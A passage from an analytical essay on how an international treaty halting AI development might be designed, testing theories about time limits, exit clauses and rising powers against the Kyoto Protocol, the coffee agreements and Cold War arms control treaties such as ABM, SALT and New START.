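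### Rising powers and the price of leaving

Rational design theory does not include power as a separate cause. Koremenos and colleagues explain that formal models of power had not produced compelling results. They add that leaving it out would distort their findings only if power were correlated with the causes they did include, such as uncertainty about the state of the world. They consider that unlikely, because such uncertainty usually comes from technology or nature.

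This defense fits AI poorly because the technology that creates the uncertainty might also redistribute power. If Washington and Beijing wrote an easy exit into a halt treaty, F1 would explain it by their uncertainty about AI, but they might have done it because each expected to be stronger later.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) develops this second explanation. If a state that expects to become more powerful accepts terms that make leaving difficult, it gives up the chance to use its future strength to get a better deal. Before joining, it will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause, a sunset clause or a text that is not legally binding.

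Applying the argument to an AI halt requires knowing which state is rising, and the two governments may disagree about that. China might expect to catch up as chips and algorithms spread. The United States might expect its lead to widen because better AI would speed up its research. In an invented example, a halt is worth 10 a year for ten years, and the two states would split it 5–5 at first. A state that expects to grow stronger thinks it could raise its share to 7 after five years by threatening to leave, for an average of 6 a year. If leaving would harm it so much that nobody would believe the threat, it will want 6 a year from the start. A state that expects its share to fall to 3 after five years will settle for 4 a year.

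| What the governments expect | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Can they agree on a treaty with a costly exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect China to grow stronger. | 4 | 6 | Yes, if China gets 6. |
| Each expects to grow stronger itself. | 6 | 6 | No, because they need 12 and have 10. |
| Each expects the other to grow stronger. | 4 | 4 | Yes, with 2 to spare. |

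A treaty that was easy to leave could start at 5–5 in all three cases. In the second row, both governments would sign it because each expected to win the later renegotiation, and one of them would be wrong. An exit as difficult as the one in Article XV would suit two governments that each feared falling behind, but two confident governments would reject it.

A long dormant stage makes the problem worse, since the balance of power could shift several times before the treaty limited anyone's training. States can rely on stable institutions, but Koremenos and colleagues observe that stability also lets pressure build as conditions change, partly because old arrangements give rising powers too little weight. A state that had overtaken its rival during that stage would have the most to gain from leaving just before activation.

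The argument about rising powers also offers some hope, because it helps to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining over time. If states resist treaties that are hard to leave mainly while they are unsure who will end up stronger, Washington and Beijing might start with an easy exit and agree to a harder one once their relative positions had settled. The argument also helps to explain why agreements among many states are more likely to be easy to leave than agreements between two. That is compatible with F3, the conjecture that larger groups choose less flexibility, since F3 may not hold for withdrawal clauses.

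However, power does not determine terms in any simple way. The United States was far stronger than North Korea when it tried to stop the North's nuclear program, yet it offered to supply nuclear reactors instead of relying on coercion. Koremenos and colleagues attribute this to North Korea's near-total economic isolation, which meant sanctions could do little damage. China might be in a similar position on AI if it learned to make its own advanced chips, because American export controls would then be much less effective.

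Duffield thinks the theory should count power among its causes, partly because power affects how badly a state suffers when it keeps a promise that its rival breaks. Adding power would change the theory's predictions but not overturn them, because a state that bargains over how hard it will be to leave a treaty is still designing the treaty in its own interest. Two confident governments would agree to the same kind of exit clause that F1 predicts, even if they knew exactly how dangerous AI was.

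## Whether uncertainty leads states to write flexible treaties

The case for putting time limits in an AI halt rests heavily on conjecture F1, that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. Some political scientists have tested F1 by studying a few institutions closely, and others by counting the terms of treaties drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. Counting can show whether treaties on uncertain subjects are more flexible, but finding out whether uncertainty was the reason requires reading what the negotiators said and wrote.

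### The eight case studies

Koremenos and colleagues concluded the 2001 rational design project by tallying the results of its eight studies. F1, which links flexibility to uncertainty, was supported in all five studies that addressed it. F2, which links flexibility to the distribution problem, was supported in three of four, and F3, which links it to the number of states, in the one study that addressed it. Across all the conjectures, uncertainty was the best-supported cause.

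| Cause | Tests | Tests that supported the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (about behavior, preferences or the state of the world) | 14 | 13 |
| Distribution problem | 9 | 7 |
| Number of actors | 5 | 4 |
| Enforcement problem | 8 | 4 |

The theory did worst on the enforcement problem, which would probably be the hardest part of an AI halt.

Five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because Koremenos and colleagues asked each contributor to discuss the conjectures most relevant to their case. They wanted to hear about negative findings, but they did not ask anyone to test F1 against rival explanations. They thought such tests exaggerate the differences between theories, and they expected critics to accuse them of rigging any test that realism or constructivism lost.

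Flexible terms are also so common that finding them proves little. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that 96 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements have some kind of flexibility. If that rate held for the institutions in the case studies, five picked at random would all be flexible about 82 percent of the time, whether or not uncertainty had anything to do with it. Uncertainty is nearly as easy to find, because almost every issue involves some, as Thompson (2010) points out in *Rational design in motion*.

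The case studies are more useful for their detail. Walter Mattli's is the only one that Koremenos and colleagues describe as dealing with fast-changing industries. He found that firms using new methods of production and exchange are likely to prefer flexible ways of settling disputes, since they are still learning about the technology. But he studied private companies choosing an arbitrator, and the money they could lose from an unfavorable ruling is a smaller risk than the war a government might lose by misjudging an AI halt.

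James Morrow studied treaties on prisoners of war. Enemies often cannot establish what happened to a prisoner or who was responsible, so states left some slack in the rules. If they had retaliated for every suspected violation, real or not, they would have been retaliating constantly. This flexibility responds to uncertainty about behavior, a link that Koremenos and colleagues had not included in their conjectures. Parties to an AI halt would face the same difficulty whenever inspectors found computing activity that they could not explain.

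John Richards found that governments sometimes deal with uncertainty by means other than flexible terms. In the aviation agreements after the Second World War, states worried about an unpredictable market and kept tight control over decisions, for example by requiring unanimous approval of fares on major routes. Koremenos and colleagues admit that they cannot say when states will choose one remedy over another. So F1, the conjecture that uncertainty leads to more flexible agreements, could be right on average and still fail for the United States and China, which might feel little need for an expiry date if each could veto any decision it disliked.

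Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's study of environmental treaties goes further against F1. They argue, much as supporters of a strict AI halt do, that states accept binding, specific rules when each side's benefits depend on the other carrying out the exact terms. The conjectures on flexibility do not account for the benefits of rigidity.

### The first random sample

A random sample avoids the worst problem of the case studies, because the researcher does not choose treaties that seem to fit. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested her model of time limits as insurance on a random sample of 145 agreements concluded between 1925 and 1986. Agreements on uncertain subjects were more likely to have a finite duration, as the model predicted, but uncertainty had no effect on whether an agreement contained an escape clause or a withdrawal clause.

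Koremenos rated uncertainty by issue area, which makes the result on duration harder to interpret. Economic and environmental treaties differ in many ways besides uncertainty, and any of those differences could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 80 of 100 economic agreements and 50 of 100 environmental agreements have time limits, which is close to the real shares in her later sample. Suppose also that 70 of the economic agreements and 30 of the environmental ones deal with uncertain subjects, and that uncertainty has no effect on time limits. We would still expect about 71 of the 100 agreements on uncertain subjects to have time limits, compared with 59 of the other 100, because more of the uncertain ones are economic.

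| How the researcher rates uncertainty | Time limits in "uncertain" agreements | Time limits in "certain" agreements | Apparent effect of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By issue area, with economics high and environment low | 80 percent | 50 percent | 30 points |
| Treaty by treaty, with both areas pooled | 71 percent | 59 percent | 12 points |
| Treaty by treaty, within economics | 80 percent | 80 percent | None |
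| Treaty by treaty, within environment | 50 percent | 50 percent | None |

The example shows that ratings by issue area cannot rule out the possibility that Koremenos's result is spurious, though the result may still be genuine. Even ratings of individual treaties can mislead if the researcher ignores each treaty's subject.

Security is the greater worry for an AI halt, because Koremenos rated uncertainty low across the whole area. Her test therefore included no security treaty that counted as highly uncertain, and an AI halt would be one. Scholars also disagree about how she rated the environment. Thompson writes that pollution-reduction agreements counted as highly uncertain, while the political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam say that environmental agreements counted as low in uncertainty. Both could be right if she treated pollution as an exception.

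In *Design in Context* (2014), Copelovitch and Putnam reanalyzed 101 bilateral agreements from the same data. They argued that rational design had overlooked "institutional context", meaning whether the prospective partners have, or once had, other agreements with each other. Uncertainty made time limits more likely only between states with prior agreements. Prior agreements themselves also made time limits more likely and exit clauses less likely.

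The insurance model suggests a possible explanation, though this is a conjecture and Copelovitch and Putnam may not share it. A time limit is worth having only if renewal talks are very unlikely to collapse, and two governments that have renegotiated successfully before can more easily believe that they won't. Two governments with no such record may prefer a treaty that has no end date but lets either side withdraw, which would also explain why exit clauses are more common in treaties between them.

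The sample of 101 agreements is small for a finding of this kind. If the agreements were split evenly by whether the subject was uncertain and whether the partners had a history, each of the four groups would have about 25. If uncertainty raised the share of new partners' agreements that had time limits from 60 to 80 percent, a standard statistical test comparing two groups of that size would miss the effect about two times in three. So uncertainty may matter between new partners too, and the sample may be too small to show it.

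Washington and Beijing could belong to either group. They have signed many agreements with each other, but none that limits AI. If only agreements on the same subject count, a halt treaty would be their first, and this data would not support using F1 to predict a time limit.

### The larger sample

Koremenos addressed some of these difficulties by building a better data set. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper with the same title as the later book, explains that researchers used background research and knowledge of the subject to rate each agreement for the problems behind it. They could assign several problems to one agreement. A second team, with no members in common, answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's terms. This separation matters because someone who has just read an expiry date might be inclined to see uncertainty in the treaty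 that contains it.

The finished sample contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, over two-thirds of them from 1970 to 1999. Koremenos (2019) explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that to rate uncertainty as high, a coder had to argue either that shocks could substantially change who gains from the agreement or that nobody knew how it would work in practice. Sixty percent of the agreements met this standard. An AI halt would meet it on both counts.

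Most agreements in this sample have a finite duration, including over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Koremenos reports that statistical tests on the sample strongly support the link between high uncertainty and time limits. In the book she goes further and calls a finite duration necessary for agreement when states are very unsure of the consequences, since they would otherwise find cooperation too risky.

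That claim does not hold for every treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, although its negotiators could hardly foresee how chemistry would develop. The claim is easier to believe as a tendency, but even then, using separate teams does not remove every source of bias. The people who rated uncertainty worked decades after most of the treaties and could know which markets had later crashed. Their background research on a commodity agreement would also often reveal that states had kept renegotiating it.

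Koremenos's 2019 essay also compares the formal treaties and executive agreements among the 76 agreements in the sample that include the United States. American presidents conclude executive agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Koremenos was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had found that treaties stay in force longer and took this as a sign that they are the more serious commitment. Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with highly uncertain subjects and far more likely to have time limits. Both differences were statistically significant.

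The comparison fits F1 but is only indirect evidence for it. Executive agreements are also much more often bilateral, and two states can replace an agreement more easily than twenty can. Uncertainty and time limits may occur together in these agreements because presidents use them for small, routine deals such as sales of surplus crops. The United States made four crop agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and amounts as markets moved.

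Coffee is a better example because the stakes were higher and the parties disagreed. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 kept prices up by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares. Many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted flexible terms. Koremenos thinks the fight over quotas would have been very hard to settle without a time limit. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement.

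She presents the case as evidence about uncertainty, but the African exporters also had good reason to expect their output to rise, and they wanted a chance to turn that into a larger quota. The case fits the argument about rising powers at least as well as it fits F1.

### Escape clauses, withdrawal clauses and vague wording

F1 covers flexibility in general, but the data support it much better for time limits than for other devices. In the 2005 test, uncertainty had no effect on escape clauses. Koremenos and colleagues also cited a comparison that counts against F1, although they used it to answer Wendt's argument that norms can lead states to rigid terms. In a random sample of 149 agreements, 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with only 5.4 percent of economic agreements.

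This is a good answer to Wendt. But in her 2019 essay Koremenos describes agricultural commodities as far more vulnerable to unforeseen shocks than human rights. If uncertainty were the main reason for escape clauses, economic agreements should have more of them than human rights agreements, yet they have less than a quarter as many. Uncertainty about how the gains will be divided does not seem to be why governments want escape clauses in human rights treaties. They may instead want to keep emergency powers, for example.

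Withdrawal clauses are so common that uncertainty can explain little about whether a treaty has one. The average agreement in the larger sample has a withdrawal clause and no escape clause. Koremenos argues that the details still vary systematically, including the length of the notice period and how long a party must wait before it may leave. If she is right, researchers testing the effect of uncertainty should compare notice periods instead of counting clauses. For an AI halt, the difference between 90 days' and 12 months' notice matters far more than whether the treaty has a withdrawal clause, since almost all treaties do.

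States can also gain flexibility by writing vaguely or by entering reservations, which are statements a state makes when it joins a treaty to exempt itself from part of it. In the larger sample, 32 percent of human rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force, against 1 percent of economic agreements. Economic agreements were also much more precise on average. Like Abbott and colleagues, Koremenos thinks states choose vague wording deliberately, and she thinks the same of reservations. She thinks they make these choices because they expect the agreement to affect their behavior. Once she accounts for the problems states were trying to solve and the characteristics of those states, human rights agreements no longer look different from the others.

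Her conclusion supports the rational design approach as a whole more than it supports F1. A government may write vaguely because it disagrees with its partners, faces a varied group of countries, or does not know what will happen. Economic agreements frequently combine exact numbers with a time limit, as the coffee quotas did, while human rights agreements frequently contain vague promises and have no end date. Governments seem to treat vagueness and short duration as alternatives at least some of the time, so a prediction that uncertainty increases "flexibility" does not establish which of the two an AI halt treaty would have.

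A long treaty can also require little of its parties. Koremenos observes that the coffee agreements, which expired every few years, arguably required much more of the United States than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. An AI halt with no end date and loose definitions might likewise restrain its parties less than a strict five-year one.

### Watching negotiators choose

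These statistics don't show why a particular government wanted a time limit. Thompson tried to find out by tracing the climate negotiations from 1995 to 2001 through detailed meeting summaries, government proposals, a commissioned history of the talks and interviews with participants. He reasoned that if F1 explained the outcome, the record should contain more than an uncertain subject and a flexible treaty. It should also show that governments worried uncertainty would prevent agreement, considered flexibility as a solution, and bargained over its form.

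He compared F1, the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to write flexible treaties, with two other explanations: that powerful states imposed the terms that suited them, or that states facing high costs used flexibility to reduce them. F1 was likely to hold for climate treaties, so it would be informative if it failed there.

The Kyoto Protocol, which 159 nations adopted in December 1997, fits quite well with F1, the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to write flexible treaties. The protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–12 to an average of 5.2 percent below the 1990 level. Negotiators had worried from the start about how severe warming would be, which regions it would hurt and what the cuts would cost. Before the final talks, American, British and Canadian officials recommended flexibility, and the Americans and British cited uncertainty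 as a reason. Every proposal from a delegation called for reviews based on the latest science.

The treaty let the parties renegotiate their targets every five years and withdraw with one year's notice. It also gave governments several ways to meet a target, which Thompson calls means flexibility. They could cut emissions at home, plant forests, pay for projects abroad or buy credits from other countries. A government could adjust the mix as circumstances changed, without suspending its obligation or reopening the treaty.

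States disagreed about how much flexibility to allow. The European Union wanted a list of mandatory policies for all industrialized countries, and many developing countries opposed letting rich countries earn credits abroad. F1 treats states as if uncertainty affected them all alike, so it cannot easily explain why they wanted such different amounts of flexibility. Costs alone do not explain these differences either, because the EU accepted an 8 percent cut, the deepest of any, while arguing for limits on the cheaper ways of achieving it.

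The parties made the rules more flexible again after Kyoto, but Thompson found that uncertainty was no longer the main reason. Studies had given governments a clearer picture of what compliance would cost. The United States, Canada and Japan, which faced high costs, pushed for generous credits for forests and farmland and unlimited use of trading. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would not submit the protocol to the Senate.

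His decision gave the remaining holdouts great power because the protocol could enter into force only if it was ratified by industrialized countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's emissions. Without the American share of 36.1 percent and Russia's 17.4 percent, only 46.5 percent would have remained, so Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia threatened not to ratify and nearly doubled its allowance for forest credits, from 17.6 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year. By the time the negotiators finished, the average cut had shrunk from 5.2 percent to about 2 percent.

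The treaty had become more flexible mostly because of a combination of costs and bargaining power. A researcher who compared only the subject and the final text would have counted the change as further support for F1, because the climate was still uncertain. Thompson also found that governments used uncertainty as an argument. Oil exporters asked for more studies before the talks began, and large consumers of fossil fuels stressed the unknowns more as a binding treaty came closer. F1 assumes that uncertainty comes from outside the negotiation, but here it was partly a bargaining tactic.

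The years between the Kyoto Protocol's adoption and its first obligations resemble the dormant stage of a standby AI treaty. Governments had agreed to a limit that did not yet restrain them, and those that expected to suffer most from it used the wait to weaken it. In an AI treaty, a government whose companies had moved ahead during the dormant stage could ask for exemptions by arguing that the science had changed. Ratifying every central term at the start would prevent parties from threatening to withhold ratification, as Russia did, though they could still threaten to leave.

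Thompson distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, which may help in reading F1. States tend to want terms that let them revise the whole agreement when uncertainty affects them all alike, as the basic science of warming did, and terms that let individual states adjust when it affects some more than others. He offers this as a proposition for others to test, since it comes from a single case. For AI, doubt about whether a training run of a given size is dangerous would favor joint reviews of the treaty, while doubt about which country's economy a halt would hurt most would lead to demands for individual exemptions.

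### How close any test comes to an AI halt

All of the statistical tests cover agreements that states concluded, so they provide little evidence about negotiations that failed, and an AI halt could easily be one of those. Suppose that rivals facing an uncertain technology begin 100 negotiations, 50 over treaties with a time limit and 50 over treaties without one. Fifteen of the first group succeed, and five of the second. Three-quarters of the signed treaties would then have time limits, and F1 would look strong, even though 35 of the 50 negotiations over time-limited treaties had failed.

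Thompson cites two studies from 2008, one of the trade regime and one of the climate agreements, which found that flexibility can increase participation. A single secret violation could not be decisive in trade or climate, but it might be in an AI halt.

The cases closest to an AI halt each share only part of its situation.

| Case | Relationship between the parties | Technology | Reason for the flexible terms |
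|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial arbitration | Private firms in a dispute | Changing fast in some industries | Firms were still learning about new methods. |
| Prisoners of war | Wartime enemies | Of little importance | Nobody could be sure who had broken the rules. |
| Kyoto Protocol and later talks | Economic competitors | Uncertain costs over decades | Uncertainty at first, then costs and bargaining power. |
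| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | Nuclear rivals and states without nuclear weapons | Uncertain military and civilian value | States without the weapons resisted a permanent promise. |

The nonproliferation treaty is the closest case to an AI halt treaty. Koremenos uses it as her main case study of uncertainty and time limits, and it concerned a technology with both military and civilian uses. The United States and the Soviet Union, on the same side, bargained long and hard over its duration with the states that would give up nuclear weapons, and eventually compromised on a limited term.

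The countries that would carry the main burden resisted a permanent treaty. The two rivals kept their own weapons, so they could favor a permanent treaty without giving up much. In an AI halt, the United States and China would have to give up the most. F1 predicts that they would want a time limit because they could not foresee the value of what they were giving up. An explanation based on how much they would give up makes the same prediction, and the case cannot easily distinguish the two explanations.

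Koremenos (2019) notes that superpower arms control treaties also had finite durations. In these treaties, the rivals did restrain themselves. The larger sample, of 234 agreements, includes almost all of the major arms control agreements, so it suits this question better than the 2005 sample. But economic agreements account for much of the overall result, and an effect that is strong in coffee and sugar agreements may not be strong in arms control.

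The evidence therefore supports F1, the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to write flexible treaties, for time limits but not for escape clauses. Treaties on uncertain subjects do tend to have time limits, most reliably in economic matters and perhaps only between states that have dealt with each other before. F1 is little help in predicting whether a treaty will have a withdrawal clause. The reasons that negotiators gave at Kyoto lend it some support, which faded once the costs became clear. For a treaty among rivals over a technology that changes within months, F1 is a reasonable first guess, but it has had no close test.

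A comparison among arms control treaties could change this judgment. Researchers would rate how fast each weapon was changing when negotiations began, without looking at the treaty's terms, and compare only treaties where cheating was about equally tempting. If treaties on fast-changing weapons had time limits more often, and the negotiating records showed that both rivals asked for them because they could not foresee the technology, F1 would become a good guide to an AI halt. If those treaties had no more time limits than the rest, or if only the side that expected to gain ground had asked for one, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to predict an expiry date. Statistics alone probably cannot settle the matter, because telling a 60 percent share of time limits from an 80 percent share takes about 80 treaties in each group, and rivals have probably not signed that many. Most of the evidence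 would have to come from the archives.

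## Whether time limits and exit clauses help strategic agreements last

Conjecture F1 is about which terms states write into a treaty, not what those terms do once the treaty is in force. A time limit could help a treaty last by giving a disappointed party reason to wait for the end date instead of withdrawing, or it could end a treaty that both sides would otherwise have kept.

The most useful evidence comes from rivals that limited their own weapons, because each gave up something that might have helped it against the other. The table lists the terms and notice periods the parties agreed to. The second case had no written text.

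| Agreement | Term | Exit and notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To 31 December 1936, then open-ended | Two years' notice, no reason needed; one party's notice ended the treaty for all | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. |
| Nuclear test moratorium (1958) | None | None | The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. |
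| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Unlimited | Three months | It is still in force. |
| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years | Six months | It lapsed in October 1977, but both sides went on observing it. |
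| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in June 2002. |
| Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in August 2019. |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | It expired in December 2009. |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. |

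Among the treaties between Washington and Moscow, the two without an end date lasted about 30 and 31 years, and the three with end dates lasted 5, 15 and 15. No party withdrew early from any of those three, but that could be luck rather than a sign that states tolerate a treaty more readily when it has an end date. The two unlimited treaties had about one withdrawal for every 30 years in force. At that rate, the combined 35 years of the other three would pass without a withdrawal about one time in three by chance.

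### The two agreements of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defenses against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Either party could leave either agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The two agreements are about as close as arms control comes to an experiment on time limits, because they had the same parties, signing date and exit clause, although they covered different weapons.

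The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, set equal defensive limits. Each side could defend its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per side.

The offensive limits allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. In the letter that sent both texts to Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 American land-based intercontinental missile launchers and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 missile launchers on modern submarines, against 710 for the United States. Washington accepted this because it was ahead in warheads, having learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target (a technique known as MIRV).

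Neither government could have made the Interim Agreement's limits permanent without a much harder fight, so they agreed that the limits would not prejudice the terms of a later treaty. When Congress approved the agreement, members asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with fewer strategic weapons than the Soviet Union. The two governments got around this distribution problem, which is the one behind conjecture F2, by keeping the agreement's term short.

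Washington also expected to be stronger when the five years ended. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to Henry Kissinger's office, admit that the United States could not race the Soviets in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978. Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, and a new American submarine would not be ready until about the time the agreement ended. A five-year freeze would hold back Soviet production while the United States had nothing new to build. The notes are talking points for persuading critics, so they may make the bargain look cleverer than it was. Even so, they fit the argument that a rising power avoids locking in today's terms.

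Uncertainty about technology does not explain the difference nearly as well. Missile defense was the less predictable of the two subjects. The briefing notes describe the defense of missile silos as still only a concept, and the negotiators worried about defenses that nobody had invented yet. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they agreed to discuss specific limits if either side created a system "based on other physical principles". They gave missile defense an unlimited term, although F1 would predict a time limit, and dealt with the uncertainty by other means, such as a review every five years and a joint commission to discuss compliance and amendments.

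The easy exit made the ABM Treaty's unlimited term a weaker commitment than it looks. According to the briefing notes, the United States could leave if Soviet missiles became too threatening, and would have lost nothing. The United States also in effect added its own five-year condition on 9 May 1972, when its negotiators told the Soviets that failure to agree on fuller offensive limits within that time could be grounds for leaving.

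### What became of them

The five years passed without a fuller treaty, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. It had little reason to leave, because the treaty limited missile defenses and the United States had deactivated its only site by 1976.

Renewing the Interim Agreement was much harder. At a November 1974 press briefing in Vladivostok, the record of which is at the Ford Library, an American official described an attempt that July to extend it by two or three years. The negotiators had tried to offset the unequal launcher numbers by allowing the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. They found it very difficult to work out how many of these missiles would make up for a given gap in launchers, and both sides had new weapons about to enter production.

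A year's delay before the SALT talks began made the buildup of warheads worse. *SALT Treaties* recounts that the opening slipped from the fall of 1968 to late 1969, and that the United States successfully tested MIRV warheads in the meantime, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs, and both sides increased their warhead numbers while keeping to the launcher limits.

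The Interim Agreement lapsed in October 1977, and each government announced that it would keep observing the limits while talks continued. They signed SALT II in June 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both sides also broadly kept to its terms until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The limits on launchers lasted about nine years past their legal term. An expired agreement can keep working if neither side wants to be the first to break it, although neither has much protection if the other changes its mind.

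The ABM Treaty survived two serious disputes in the 1980s. In 1985, two years after launching a program to build a missile shield, the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defenses that used new physical principles. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and a later administration dropped the claim. The other dispute was over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the treaty's rules on where such radars could stand. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

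If the ABM Treaty had also had a five-year term, the parties would have had to renew it in 1977, 1982 and 1987. The first two renewals would probably have been easy. The third would have come when the White House wanted a missile shield and could have ended the treaty by declining to renew it. The actual treaty had no end date, so Reagan would have had to announce a withdrawal, and he never did. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that an unlimited term can help an agreement survive a bad decade.

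The ABM Treaty's unlimited term did not reassure the Soviet Union, because either side could withdraw on six months' notice. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked Ronald Reagan to promise not to use the withdrawal clause for ten years. A ten-year treaty that nobody could leave would have been worth more to the Soviet Union than an unlimited one with a six-month exit.

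President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and it took effect six months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He wanted to build missile defenses against attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that Russian President Vladimir Putin still regarded the treaty as a source of stability. Russia responded by renouncing START II, which had never entered into force, but did not rush to build its own defenses. The notice period gave everyone six months to prepare but did not change Bush's mind.

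### A treaty that reached its end date

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had a ten-year term that the parties could extend only once, by up to five years. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although the treaty had only a withdrawal clause and no escape clause that would have allowed a suspension. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they still observed the numerical limits. Those limits probably lasted three years longer than they would have if Russia had withdrawn,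 but without inspections or data exchanges each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, and President Trump ignored the offer. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but China refused to take part. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible.

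Negotiators from the two countries agreed in Abu Dhabi that week to start talks as soon as possible. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump said in October that he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi (the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, was still describing a treaty among all the nuclear powers as a possibility (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*,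 2026).

New START might have ended even without an expiry date. Trump had taken the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019, after his administration accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, and that treaty had no end date. But to leave an unlimited New START, he would have had to give notice and state his reasons, and the limits would have stayed in force until he did. Because the treaty had an end date, he could let the limits lapse by ignoring Russia's offer to keep observing them.

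Supporters of time limits expect states to use what they have learned when a treaty expires. By 2026, the United States and Russia had learned that it no longer made sense to leave China's nuclear forces out of a treaty. But this made agreement harder, because China did not want to take part.

### Preparing for the last day

Finke worries that AI developers would spend the final years of a halt preparing to resume. Two earlier halts ended in much the same way.

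The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the five main naval powers from building new battleships for ten years, with some exceptions, and limited Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage. Finke cites its relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause if every capable state joins. He is right that no member could lawfully leave during its first 13 years. But one country's notice was enough to end the treaty for everyone, and Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in time to end it on the earliest date allowed.

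Under a later treaty, the ban on new battleships also ran to the end of 1936. Britain began building two on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Japan had spent the notice period designing the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, and began building the first that November. Two years' notice did not prevent a race, but it gave Japan's rivals warning and time to prepare.

The Washington treaty also had an escape clause, which is rare in arms control. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. No party appears to have used it.

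In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty without Japan. It included an "escalator clause" that allowed them to exceed its limits if an outside power did so. In 1938 they used the clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaty survived a little longer as a result, but its limits became looser over time.

The nuclear test moratorium had no notice period. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would announce it first. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It must have been preparing for months, because dozens of tests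 followed that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States could carry out only small underground tests at first and did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

The moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed from 1958 to 1961 is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI halt, since it stopped a kind of research that each side believed might give it an advantage. It lasted almost three years without a written agreement, but the Soviet Union gave the Americans only two days' warning before it resumed testing. In 1963 the same three states signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has an unlimited term and requires three months' notice of withdrawal. It has survived for more than 60 years, but it also allowed underground tests, so none of the three had to give up developing new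 bombs.

### Renewal and notice in the nonproliferation treaty

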